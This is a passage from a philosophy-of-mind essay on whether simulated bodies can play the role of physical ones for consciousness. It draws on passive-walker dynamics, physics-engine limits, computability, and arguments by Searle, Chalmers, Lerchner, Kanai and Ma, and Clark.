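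Kurz and Stergiou's study shows that a simulation can predict the direction of a change in walking without reproducing anyone's exact movements. They added a push from the trailing foot to Garcia's model and found that $\lambda$, the largest Lyapunov exponent, rose as the push became stronger. They then tested 19 people on a treadmill while a cable pulled them forwards with a force of 0, 3, 6 or 9 per cent of their weight. The exponent for the movements of their hips, knees and ankles also rose with the pull. This is a loose test, because people, unlike the model, have knees and muscles and move noisily, and a pull at the waist differs from a push from the foot. Still, the model correctly predicted that the exponent would rise.

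There is also a mathematical reason to trust some chaotic simulations, called *shadowing*. A simulated path that drifts away from the exact path with the same starting point may stay close to another exact path, with a slightly different starting point. Take a state that doubles at every step, measured as a position around a circle so that it can't run off to infinity. The simulator adds a small error $e_n$ at step $n$, never larger than $\delta$, so its path follows $x_{n+1} = 2x_n + e_{n+1}$. Now start an exact path, $y_{n+1} = 2y_n$, at

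$$y_0 = x_0 + \frac{e_1}{2} + \frac{e_2}{4} + \frac{e_3}{8} + \cdots$$

The two paths start within $\delta$ of each other and stay that close forever. Each future error contributes a tiny amount to the starting point. This amount doubles at each step and reaches the right size just when the simulator makes that error.

Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved that shadowing works for a class of chaotic systems called hyperbolic, in which nearby states separate or converge at a steady minimum rate. For other systems, mathematicians can sometimes verify shadowing over a long but limited time. In 1987 Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi did so for ten million steps of the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaos. The walker's motion changes abruptly at each landing and it can fall over, so it isn't obviously hyperbolic. But it becomes chaotic in the same way as the logistic map.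 *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (2022) cites work by Zhao and colleagues on the slopes at which the number of steps in the walker's repeating pattern doubles. The gaps between these slopes shrink by a ratio that approaches the Feigenbaum constant, about 4.67, as they do in the logistic map and many other systems. A simulator can reproduce this kind of pattern even if it gets many physical details wrong.

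Shadowing guarantees only a path that obeys the simulator's own equations. If those equations are wrong, the simulation can show the wrong type of behaviour. Coleman and Ruina built a toy that walked stably, although their simulations had not predicted it. If their model left out whatever kept the toy upright, smaller time steps would not have corrected the prediction.

### Contact, friction and soft materials

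Garcia's model assumes that the foot lands without slipping or bouncing. A general-purpose simulator has to calculate what happens when two things touch, and this is where physics engines simplify most. Real surfaces deform slightly where they meet, and the force between them depends on how they deform. Most engines for robotics treat hard objects as perfectly rigid or let them overlap a little and push them apart with a spring. Kurtz and Castro trace these methods to computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. These engines also use fixed time steps, which cause other faults. For example, an object moving at 5 metres per second travels a centimetre in 2 milliseconds, so with steps of that length it can pass through a thin wall between one calculation and the next.

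Friction is awkward because a surface at rest can push back with any force up to a limit. If $f_n$ is the force that presses two surfaces together and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, the limit is $\mu f_n$. To avoid having to find the right force, many simulators make friction depend smoothly on the sliding speed $v$. Kurtz and Castro use

$$f = \mu f_n \frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2+v_s^2}},$$

where $v_s$ is a small speed that the user chooses. This formula gives no friction at all when nothing moves, so a block on a slope can never quite stay still. With $\mu = 0.5$ on a slope of three in ten, friction holds the block's speed steady at $0.75\,v_s$. Kurtz and Castro can set $v_s$ as low as 0.1 millimetres per second, which lets the block creep about 27 centimetres in an hour. The corresponding settings in some established programs are a hundred or a thousand times higher.

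The block's creep shrinks with $v_s$, but more precise calculation does not remove some other faults. In MuJoCo, a popular engine, sliding objects hover slightly above the surface, at a height that depends on their speed. Kurtz and Castro point out that smaller time steps do not remove this gap, but their own method does. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) argues for testing engines on simple movements with known exact solutions, to separate such engine errors from other reasons why a robot might fail.

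Different physics engines can simulate the same robot wrongly in different ways. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot's body kept twisting left and right in Isaac Gym, while in MuJoCo its feet slid even when it stood still. Changing MuJoCo's friction settings reduced the sliding, but only by giving the feet an unrealistic grip. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a fault in standard tests of robot skills. The simulated robot puts an object in the right place, the engine's contact calculation then throws the object out, and the test counts this as the robot's failure.

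Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared physics engines with real objects. They recorded about 1,560 trials, including bouncing balls, flung cloth and twisted foam, with a motion-capture system accurate to a millimetre. They also measured the objects' friction, stiffness and other properties, and used these values, with otherwise default settings, to recreate 14 kinds of experiment in three engines (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton). To judge the engines' errors, they calculated how much individual real trials differed from the average real trial. No engine was accurate in every kind of experiment, and the largest discrepancies came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid soft objects.

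These are some of the places where bodies are supposed to do their most useful work. A passive walker depends on the impact of its foot, and an octopus arm on how soft material bends. So present simulators tend to be weakest where morphological computation is most interesting. This doesn't show that the physics can't be simulated accurately, because current engines simplify it. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says that most engines trade realism for speed, simplifying the deformation of soft materials, varying friction and rolling resistance, among other things. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) also mentions coarse time steps. Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't tune the engines, and tuning can help a good deal. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), fitting MuJoCo's contact settings to real data reduced the average error in an object's path from 1.14 to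 0.73, about 36 per cent. The remaining error suggests that the engine's equations are too simple. Better equations for contact already exist, and Kurtz and Castro note that engineers who design cars and aircraft have used experimentally tested ones for decades.

Roboticists can often tolerate simulation errors. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real worlds, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given controller does in each. A controller that copes with many slightly different worlds can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. For example, controllers trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. Other controllers learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes and then fail in reality, much as some evolved circuits have come to rely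 on physical effects that nobody had modelled. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary for transferring skills to real robots. A theory of consciousness might require a closer match, but its proponents would have to explain which differences matter and why.

### Could a body do something uncomputable?

Better equations and smaller steps can reduce all these errors. A more serious obstacle would be a bodily process that no program could calculate, even with unlimited time and memory. The Church–Turing thesis does not rule this out, because it covers only calculations that a person could do by following rules. It holds that a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, can do all of them. The *physical Church–Turing thesis* extends the idea to nature. In its strong form, it holds that a computer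 could calculate the behaviour of any physical system as accurately as we like, but nobody has proved this. Gualtiero Piccinini describes a more modest version, on which no device that people could use as a computer can compute more than a Turing machine can. Even if that version is true, a body might have no accurate simulation, because it might do something uncomputable that nobody could use to get answers.

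The best-known challenge comes from Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who studied the wave equation in 1981. This equation describes sound, among other things. They found a starting wave that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, but whose later form it can't. A simple example in the same spirit shows how this can happen. Imagine a perfectly round wave in three dimensions, at rest at first, with height $f(r)$ at distance $r$ from the centre. If it travels at speed 1, its height at the centre after one unit of time is

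$$f(1) + f'(1).$$

The answer depends on the slope of the starting wave, $f'(1)$, as well as its height, and a computable wave can have an uncomputable slope. To construct one, number all computer programs, run them all side by side, and let $a(k)$ be the number of the $k$-th program to finish. Near $r = 1$, let the starting wave be

$$f(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-a(k)}\,4^{-k}\sin\!\big(4^k(r-1)\big).$$

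The ripples become lower so quickly that a computer can calculate the height to any accuracy from a limited number of terms. But they also become narrower, so their steepness doesn't shrink in the same way. At $r = 1$ the height is zero and the slope is

$$f'(1) = 2^{-a(1)} + 2^{-a(2)} + 2^{-a(3)} + \cdots$$

In binary, the $n$-th digit of this number is 1 if program $n$ eventually finishes and 0 if it runs for ever. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so no program can calculate the height of the wave at the centre to every accuracy we might choose.

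One reply is that the example works because the program receives the starting wave's heights but not its slopes, while the physics depends on both. Pour-El and Richards themselves showed that the uncomputability disappears if we measure differences between waves by their energy, which takes slopes into account. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that a program can calculate the later wave given the starting slopes as well as the heights.

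Another reply is that no such wave could exist in a real material. If the unit of distance is a metre, the seventeenth ripple is less than 0.4 nanometres long, roughly the distance between atoms. Air, water and flesh have no finer ripples, and a computer can add up the first seventeen terms. Physicists also use wave equations for things not made of atoms, such as light, so this reply doesn't prove the physical Church–Turing thesis. But a body whose contribution depended on such a wave would be very unlike any that biologists know, and nobody has found evidence of one.

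### Does noise make the last digits irrelevant?

The wave example requires unlimited precision, and so do other proposals for going beyond Turing machines. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a neural network could compute things a Turing machine can't if its connection strengths were exact real numbers, because one such number can store infinitely many digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen later showed that realistic noise reduces such a network to the power of a finite-state automaton, which is less than that of a Turing machine. Bodies are noisy too, because their molecules jostle, their temperature varies and the ground beneath them changes. A body can't reliably use digits far below the level of this noise, so a simulator doesn't need them to reproduce what the body reliably does.

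But noise can matter on a slope where the walker's gait is chaotic, because a jolt of a nanometre can soon change where the foot lands. A simulator can't reproduce the particular jolts a real walker receives, but it can produce random jolts of the same size and frequency. If some of the real jolts are truly random, as quantum mechanics suggests, the simulator can generate its own from a physical source of randomness.

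Simulations can also go wrong by having too little noise. Hauser, Nakajima and Füchslin (2014) discuss soft bodies used as reservoirs that learn to produce a rhythm and receive their own output as feedback. A simulated body trained on clean data produces an almost perfect rhythm until the feedback is connected, and then tiny numerical errors drive it off course. If the training data contain noise, the body learns to return to the rhythm after a disturbance. The silicone octopus arm needed no added noise because its sensors and the water around it supplied it. Adding random numbers to the simulation removed the real arm's advantage.

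### What a simulation costs

Even when a program can calculate what a body does, it may need far more resources than the body. Füchslin and colleagues give the example of $n$ particles that all affect one another. A simulator has to work through $n(n-1)/2$ pairs at each time step, so its running time grows roughly as $n^2$ and its memory use as $n$. The real particles all interact at once, and the time they take hardly depends on $n$, although the time needed to set them up usually grows in proportion to $n$.

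A thousand particles form about half a million pairs, but a gram of silicone contains nearly $10^{23}$ atoms, which form several times $10^{45}$ pairs. A supercomputer that handled $10^{18}$ pairs per second would need billions of times the age of the universe to compute a single time step.

However, this calculation assumes that every atom affects every other and that the computer has to deal with each pair. In a solid, atoms mainly affect their neighbours, so the work grows roughly in proportion to $n$. For long-range forces, some methods keep the work growing only slightly faster than $n$. Processors can also share the work, and with one for every few atoms, the time per step can stay almost constant as $n$ grows. Also, nobody simulates a leg atom by atom. The spring network that learned to control a robot arm had only 78 springs.

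This comparison doesn't remove Miłkowski's doubt that robots can often exploit such systems for control. The body saves effort only compared with a simulation of that body, and a controller may not need one. Nobody would have calculated the forces between the atoms in a robot's legs to make it walk, so McGeer's walker doesn't save that work. The saving is more relevant to design. Hoffmann and Müller say that an advantage of using the body should be that engineers don't have to model its physics. But without a model, they have to build several bodies and test each one with a controller.

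Some of the computing time comes from idealisation. Kurtz and Castro note that calculating the forces between perfectly rigid objects with friction is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Real stones deform slightly, so the fact that a heap of them settles in a second or two doesn't show that stones are better than computers at hard problems. A simulator that also lets the stones deform avoids the NP-hard problem but needs very short time steps. A contact that acts like a spring of stiffness $k$ on a mass $m$ typically limits a simple simulator to steps of about $2\sqrt{m/k}$. For a mass of 100 grams and a stiffness of ten million newtons per metre, this is 0.2 milliseconds, and a contact a hundred times stiffer needs steps a tenth as long.

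Computers can already simulate jointed robots made of rigid parts at least as fast as real time. Kurtz and Castro simulated a two-armed robot tipping kitchen utensils out of a bin onto a wire dish rack at more than three times real speed, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once. Speed matters if a simulated body has to work with something outside the computer, such as a person or a real robot. If the controller, the body and its surroundings are all simulated, a slow computer delays them all equally, so a simulated leg still swings forward in time to catch the next step, even if the computer takes a week to simulate the step.

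A simulation doesn't always use more energy either. The walker with knees and swinging arms used 1.3 watts. A simulation of Garcia's model might need a hundred operations per time step and a thousand time steps per second of walking. On a processor that uses 30 watts to do ten billion operations per second, each second of walking would take 0.0003 joules, a few thousand times less than the real machine uses. But the real machine uses its energy to move almost five kilograms of metal down a ramp, while the processor only produces a description of a much simpler walker.

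Quantum systems are the hardest to simulate. Exactly describing $n$ interacting two-state quantum particles generally takes $2^n$ numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But an ordinary computer with enough memory and time could do the calculation, and a quantum computer could do many such calculations with far less of both. There is also no evidence that springs, tendons or soft fingertips rely on this kind of physics to help a controller.

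High cost is therefore a reason to expect that nobody will build a simulation, or at least not soon, but it isn't a reason to think that the simulation would fail to do something if it ran. An argument from cost to impossibility would also need the premise that the body's contribution depends on detail too fine for any machine to calculate. That seems unlikely for the contributions roboticists have studied. The silicone arm, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but its readout received only ten numbers at a time.

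## Does computing a body's dynamics explicitly change their role?

Even if a simulator calculates a body's motion as accurately and quickly as anyone could want, it has to compute every force, whereas a real springy leg bends and recovers without any such calculation. Some people think a simulated body must still be as good as a real one, because it gives the controller the same results. Others think it can't take any work off the controller, because a processor is doing everything.

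### An argument for simulated bodies

The case for simulated bodies rests on three premises:

1. Passive dynamics matter to consciousness because they compute something for the agent.
2. Anything that computes the same thing in the same place in the agent's organisation matters equally.
3. A physics engine can do so.

Therefore swapping a physical body for a simulated one makes no difference to whether an agent is conscious. This doesn't imply that any simulation is conscious.

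The phrase "in the same place" matters because a result is useful only if it reaches the right parts of the agent. *Does a Functioning Mind Need a Functioning Body?* (Johnson, 2005) gives an example from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who suggested that the brain uses bodily states to direct attention. Someone who sees an act of violence may suddenly feel sick, and the nausea forces many mental processes to attend to the danger at once. A program that calculated the same nausea but reported it to only one of these processes would not have this effect.

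Someone who thinks that bodies matter to consciousness can still doubt premise 1. Müller and Hoffmann deny that the passive walker computes, as does Miłkowski, and their reasons apply to most springy legs. Even if a body does compute, that may not be why it matters. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, says that digestion, like any physical process, carries out some computation. But a computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion. Similarly, a tendon might compute something and yet matter to consciousness only because it stores energy. Anyone who takes this view has to say what the body contributes and why that would affect experience. A robot's simpler controller isn't evidence for this view, since it shows only that the body has reduced what the controller has to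 do.

The argument can also be made without the word "compute". In this version, passive dynamics matter because of their role in the agent's organisation, anything that plays the same role matters equally, and a physics engine can play it. An opponent then has to identify something a real leg does that a simulated leg can't, such as holding up a real person, and explain why consciousness depends on it.

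Denying premise 2 means holding that two agents could differ in consciousness even if they and their bodies compute all the same things and the results go to the same places. This requires rejecting the computational form of functionalism and naming the physical difference that matters. Johnson distinguishes parts of the body that another material could replace without changing the mind from parts that influence the mind and have no such replacement. He adds that "no replacement" can mean that the body just does the job faster or with less energy, or, in a stronger sense, that nothing else could physically do it, and only the stronger sense counts against premise 2.

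If the objection to premise 3 is that simulators are inaccurate or slow, a better simulator would answer it. A more serious objection is that a computer calculates a leg's forces only because a programmer interprets its numbers as forces. But if all computation depends on interpretation, so does whatever a real leg computes, which casts doubt on premise 1 too.

Therefore, if consciousness needs a body because of the body's role in the agent's organisation, a good enough simulation can fill that role, and flesh and springs have no special importance. A theory can still require a physical body if the body matters because of something a simulation lacks. But morphological computation doesn't support such a theory, which needs another reason to think that the missing thing affects experience.

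Some people accept simulated bodies. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment is the continual negotiation of a body's function, design and integrity, rather than simply having a body. It concludes that a program unable to move through physical space might be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. Andy Clark's functional definition of the body supports a similar view. Someone who accepts simulated bodies can still deny that a program with no body of any kind is conscious. Others look for something that a simulation lacks. Anil Seth, for example, links consciousness to life.

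### Four legs with the same force law

A hopping machine shows how these choices work out. When it lands, its single leg shortens by a distance $x$ at a speed $v$, and pushes back with a force

$$F = -kx - cv.$$

The term $-kx$ is the force of a spring, and $-cv$ is the force of a damper, like the shock absorber in a car. Let $k$ be 10,000 newtons per metre and $c$ be 100 newton-seconds per metre. When the leg has shortened by 5 centimetres and momentarily stops, it pushes back with 500 newtons and has stored $\frac{1}{2}kx^2$, or 12.5 joules. Once per hop, a controller detects the landing and commands a small extra push to replace the energy lost in the damper.

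If the leg contains a real spring and damper, the controller does nothing else. The spring pushes back because the landing compressed it, and it stores the energy until the leg extends again.

A stiff leg can imitate this with a motor. Sensors measure $x$ and $v$, and the controller calculates $-kx - cv$ and commands that force, perhaps a thousand times a second. The imitation is never perfect, because the motor responds to where the leg was a moment ago. If the delay is $\tau$, the spring term becomes approximately

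$$-kx(t-\tau) \approx -kx + k\tau v,$$

so the delay cancels $k\tau$ of the damping. A delay of 1 millisecond removes a tenth of it. A delay of 10 milliseconds removes nearly all of it, and the leg would go on bouncing where the real one settles. The motor also has to supply the energy for the rebound. It can recover some of this by acting as a generator during landing and charging the battery.

In a fully simulated machine, the physics engine calculates the force and updates $x$ and $v$, while a separate control program determines when to push. The last machine is a hybrid. The physical controller from the sprung leg exchanges signals with a computer that simulates the leg, so the simulation must run in real time.

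| Machine | What the controller computes | What something else computes | Where the leg's energy is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real spring and damper | When to push | Nothing, unless springs compute | In the spring |
| Stiff leg with a motor | When to push, and the force $-kx - cv$ | Nothing | In the battery, if the motor can charge it |
| Fully simulated leg | When to push | The force and the motion, in the physics engine | Nowhere, though the engine may keep a number for it |
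| Physical controller with a simulated leg | When to push | The force and the motion, in a separate computer | Nowhere, as above |

If a leg matters because it spares the controller work, the real spring and both simulated legs qualify, since all three spare it exactly the same amount. The stiff leg doesn't qualify, although it is made of metal and stands on real ground. If a leg has to push on something real, only the two physical legs qualify. If it has to store energy in its own material, only the real spring does. A theorist who wants to treat physical bodies as special therefore can't give offloading as the reason, because offloading groups the real spring with the simulated legs.

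The four legs also have the same functional states, in a sense that Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define mathematically. They count two states of a system as one if the system would respond identically from either of them to every possible series of future inputs. To apply this to the leg, take two copies with a mass $m$ on top, give them the same pushes, and let $d$ be the difference between their compressions. While both feet are on the ground, the pushes and gravity cancel out and

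$$m\ddot{d} = -kd - c\dot{d}.$$

The copies behave identically only if $d$ and $\dot{d}$ are both zero at the start. So each combination of $x$ and $v$ is a separate functional state, and there are no others. This holds whether a spring, a motor or a physics engine supplies the force, as long as the force follows the law.

Kanai and Ma think that matching responses of this kind aren't enough for consciousness. An enormous table listing the right response to every series of inputs would match too, so they also require the internal mechanisms to correspond. The legs may differ on this stricter test, because a physics engine has a step that multiplies $k$ by $x$, while no part of a coil spring does this separately. But it is hard to see why a spring's inner workings should matter to anyone's experience when everything outside the spring stays the same.

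### One processor, two programs

In the fully simulated machine, one processor calculates both the spring's force and the controller's commands, so the leg may no longer seem to save any computation.

However, offloading concerns the controller, not the processor that runs both the control program and the physics engine. Chalmers remarks that one physical system can contain many computational systems, as the computer on his desk does when it runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time. He also imagines a demon that simulates a whole brain in its head, and argues that if the simulated mind has experiences, the demon wouldn't share them, any more than it would share those of an ant that crawled into its skull. Similarly, the control program doesn't calculate the spring's force merely because the processor running it does.

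Without its control program, the simulated leg still rebounds after landing, though its hops gradually die away. The stiff leg without its program stops behaving like a spring, because the controller was producing the springiness.

A simulator can also fail to provide a body in this sense. A video game might show a recorded animation of a hop, which would look right but would not change if the controller pushed harder. A physics engine calculates the result of each command, so the controller can rely on the simulated leg as it would on a real one.

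Simulation does change the total amount of computation. A simulated leg reduces the agent's computation but adds to the computer's. The physics engine often doesn't perform the calculation that the controller avoids. For example, a simulator of the coffee-balloon gripper would calculate the forces between coffee grains, which no controller would have needed, rather than finger positions.

All this assumes a real boundary between the control program and the physics engine. A programmer can move the spring's formula from one to the other, so the boundary can't depend only on how someone labels the code. It is more convincing if it limits what the control program can read and change. For example, the control program might receive a landing signal and send a command to push, with no access to the physics engine's stored value of $x$. Kanai and Ma also require a simulation to preserve the relevant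 boundary between agent, body and world. Where it does, calculating the leg's force explicitly changes how the force is produced, but not the leg's role for the agent.

### Searle's simulated storm

Even so, a simulated leg may be the wrong kind of thing to play a real leg's role. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that we should no more expect a simulation of understanding to understand than expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench us. In his view, a simulation of rain, love or pain needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other. He compared the mind to lactation and photosynthesis, because simulating them produces no milk or sugar.

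The storm supports the paper's main argument, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with others. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program, because the man runs the same program without understanding the language.

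People sometimes reply that minds, unlike storms, process information, as computers do. Searle answers that if processing information involves understanding what it means, computers don't do it. If it doesn't involve understanding, then stomachs, thermostats and rainstorms process information too, and computers have no special resemblance to minds. This is also a problem for premise 1, because a springy leg computes only in the sense that a stomach does, if at all.

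But Searle's argument doesn't favour physical bodies over simulated ones. He imagines the man taking the place of a computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. If Searle is right, a chip that controls a leg with a real spring understands no more than a program that controls a simulated leg. Searle does allow that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, whatever it was made of.

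The main weakness of the storm argument is its choice of examples. Rain, fire and milk are defined partly by what they are made of or what they do to other materials. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample: a simulated calculator really calculates, so whether a simulation has the real property depends on the property. The paper distinguishes five levels at which theories locate the basis of consciousness: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. The storm argument assumes that consciousness belongs to a level that a simulation doesn't reproduce. Searle can correctly reply that a calculator understands nothing about numbers, but his argument then depends on the Chinese room, and the storm example adds little.

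A simulated leg is like the storm in that it does nothing to real objects, so nobody could stand on it. But it also resembles the calculator, because it can give the controller the same signals at the same points in a hop as a real leg does.

### Which properties survive simulation

In a paper written in 1993, Chalmers offers a general test for telling such properties apart. He defines a system's *causal topology* as the pattern of interaction among its parts, leaving out what the parts are made of and the means by which they affect one another. A property is an *organisational invariant* if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing a neuron with a chip that responds in the same way, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

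Most properties are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground could keep its causal topology, but it wouldn't be flying. If we kept replacing parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food, so a simulation of digestion is only a simulation. But if a property is an organisational invariant, a simulation with the right causal topology really has it. Chalmers stresses that a running program is a physical process, in which "circuits and voltages push each other around", and not just a set of symbols.

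He then argues that consciousness is an organisational invariant, by supposing the opposite and deriving an absurd result:

1. Suppose that two systems have the same causal topology but different experiences, because one is made of neurons and the other of silicon.
2. We could turn one into the other by replacing a few neurons at a time. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences.
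3. Take the one with more neurons, and install beside the neural circuit in question a silicon circuit that works in the same way, with a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch changes the experience, perhaps from red to blue. But the causal topology stays the same, so the person behaves as before and has no way to notice.
5. Someone could flip the switch back and forth, and the colours would dance before the person's eyes without ever being noticed. Chalmers finds this absurd, so he rejects the supposition.

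He extends this to simulation by replacing each neuron with a demon that does the same job, then merging neighbouring demons until a single demon maintains the whole pattern using marks on paper.

The same reasoning applies to bodies. Imagine a switch that connects a person's nerves either to her own leg or to a simulated leg that returns exactly the same signals. Flipping it changes nothing in her brain, so she can't notice the difference. Chalmers makes an exception for mental states that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge, since she might now falsely believe that her own leg is moving. But if the leg counts as part of her environment, he would say that her experience depends on her brain and stays the same. If the leg counts as part of her, the simulated leg preserves her experience, provided it has the same causal topology as the real one. His argument therefore supports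 premise 2 wherever we draw the boundary of the agent.

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, objects that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it, just as it can simulate a furnace but not heat a room. Heating, he says, is a dynamical property, not a computational one. His objection is clearly right about the push of a leg. Whether it also applies to feeling depends on whether feeling resembles heating, and he and Chalmers disagree about that. Chalmers could also reply that Harnad's "causal structure" includes what the parts are made of, which causal topology leaves out by definition.

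The step about noticing seems more vulnerable. If noticing is purely a matter of brain function, the person can't notice the switch, but someone who thinks experience depends on more than function has no reason to expect her to. If noticing is partly an experience, it might change along with the colours while she went on saying that nothing had happened. Chalmers replies that such noticing would be "a thin event indeed", since it couldn't affect what she thinks or does. The result is strange but not contradictory, so his argument makes organisational invariance plausible without proving it.

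### Simulation and instantiation in 2026

Several papers revived the storm argument in 2026, usually as a distinction between simulating consciousness and *instantiating* it, or actually having it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) says that even a flawless simulation of a rainstorm isn't wet, and that a simulated kidney doesn't urinate. It argues that a model could reproduce all the brain's dynamics without explaining why pain feels like anything. But a complete physical description of a living brain wouldn't explain this either, and living brains are conscious, so the lack of an explanation can't show that the simulation lacks feeling.

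Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to do without such intuitions. A researcher at Google DeepMind, he begins with what computation is:

1. Physical states don't come with labels. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards, or a list of share prices.
2. A physical process therefore counts as computation only if someone assigns its states to a set of symbols.
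3. Only an agent that already has experiences can do this. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.
4. Computation therefore depends on experience and can't be what produces it.

He defines simulation as manipulating such symbols to track the relations between concepts, and instantiation as reproducing the physical dynamics of the process itself. He notes that a graphics processor simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. He also objects to Chalmers's thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips, because a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals leaves out its metabolism and chemistry, just as a mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release a real heart's hormones. Chalmers could answer that any chemistry that affects how the system works belongs in the causal topology, so the replacement has to reproduce its effects.

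*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) grants that symbols assigned from outside depend on an observer, but argues that Lerchner's stronger conclusion needs a further premise. Suppose someone renames the stored value of $x$ in the simulated leg "share price". The number still determines the next force, and changing it still changes the rest of the hop. These effects don't depend on a mapmaker, even if the number's meaning may. Lerchner has to assume that consciousness couldn't arise from them, which a functionalist would deny. He does argue that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, and that doesn't show that brains lack pain.

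Kanai and Ma distinguish more finely between simulating and realising a computation. On their definitions, a system *externally simulates* another if an observer takes its states to stand for the other's. It *implements* a computation if its states would match those of the computation for all relevant inputs, as Chalmers also requires. It *intrinsically realises* the computation if those states are also real divisions within the system that affect how it responds to disturbances. If consciousness depends only on intrinsically realised organisation, then any system that realises the same organisation has the same conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma conclude that a critic must identify something relevant that the simulation fails to realise. This demand is reasonable, but their result assumes that consciousness depends on such organisation, much as premise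 2 does, so critics can still argue that the missing thing is physical. Proponents of integrated information theory, for instance, argue that a computer can match another system's function perfectly without matching its internal causal structure.

Lerchner also applies his argument to robot bodies. He grants that cameras and limbs can connect a robot's symbols to things in the world. But sensors turn physical forces into numbers, a program manipulates the numbers, and motors turn the results back into forces. He argues that the program deals only with symbols, so a body can't make it conscious, just as a weather model connected to live instruments doesn't become the atmosphere. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) links Lerchner's argument to Searle's answer about the robot and traces this line of thought back to Alfred Korzybski's distinction between a map and its territory.

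This description of a robot leaves out passive dynamics. When a robot lands on a real spring, the spring pushes back without any sensor, number or program in between. By Lerchner's definitions, the real leg instantiates springiness and the physics engine only simulates it. But he thinks experience depends on particular kinds of physical dynamics, and the candidates he mentions are the processes by which living things maintain themselves and regulate their use of energy. A steel spring does neither, so he gives no reason to expect a robot with real springs to be closer to consciousness than one with simulated legs.

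## Theories on which the body matters for the function it performs

A theory of consciousness on which a leg or an eye matters only for what it does for the agent is still a form of functionalism. The causal role that defines a mental state may simply include processes in the limbs and the surroundings.

In *Pressing the Flesh*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2008) calls this view *extended functionalism*. He contrasts it with the claim that specific details of the human body help to constitute some of our mental states. People who write about embodiment often hold both views without separating them, because both say that the body contributes to thinking. If someone's body changed but still played the same role in thinking, an extended functionalist would expect the mind to stay the same, while someone who thinks the details matter in themselves would expect it to change.

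One of Clark's examples of extended functionalism is an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues. Volunteers used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, one block at a time, while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the pattern surprisingly often, for instance both before and after picking up a block. Each glance seemed to collect only one fact, either the next block's colour or its position. To test this, the researchers changed a block's colour while the volunteer was looking elsewhere, and the volunteers missed most of the changes. When the task changed, people adjusted how much they relied on memory and how much they moved their eyes and head. An eye movement here does the job of looking something up in memory, so a description of the brain alone would leave out some steps of the process. Anything else that supplied the colour at the right moment could take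 the eye's place in that process.

### Ada, Adder and Odder

Clark illustrates the point with three imaginary accountants. Ada is a human who works quickly through long columns of figures by writing intermediate results on a scratchpad and looking back at them. Adder is a snake-like creature that lies on a large touch-screen. Its wriggles make symbols appear elsewhere on the screen, and it reads them by touch, in a kind of Braille. Odder has different senses from both, and does in its head some of the work that Ada does on the scratchpad and Adder does on the screen.

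Suppose all three have to add 47, 38 and 26. They add the units, get 21, write down the 1 and carry the 2. They then add the tens and the carried 2, get 11, and arrive at 111. They differ only in how they handle the carried 2.

| Accountant | Where the 2 is in the meantime | How the accountant gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | On paper | By looking |
| Adder | On the touch-screen | By touch |
| Odder | In its brain | By remembering |

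Clark says that, according to extended functionalism, we have no reason so far to think their mental states differ in any way that matters to accounting. Functionalists already accept that, within sensible limits, where in the brain an operation happens makes no difference. Clark asks why the skull or skin should be a more important boundary than any inside the brain. Adder shows that the calculation doesn't need a human body, and Odder shows that it doesn't need to happen in the same place.

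The three are not equivalent in every respect. A colleague could change Ada's 2 to a 3 while she was looking away, but couldn't do this to Odder. If a computation depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, as Chalmers argues, we have to decide which circumstances count. Ada and Odder would also differ under a functional description detailed enough to include the look of the pencil mark. Clark needs only the claim that the three are equivalent as accountants, which seems right.

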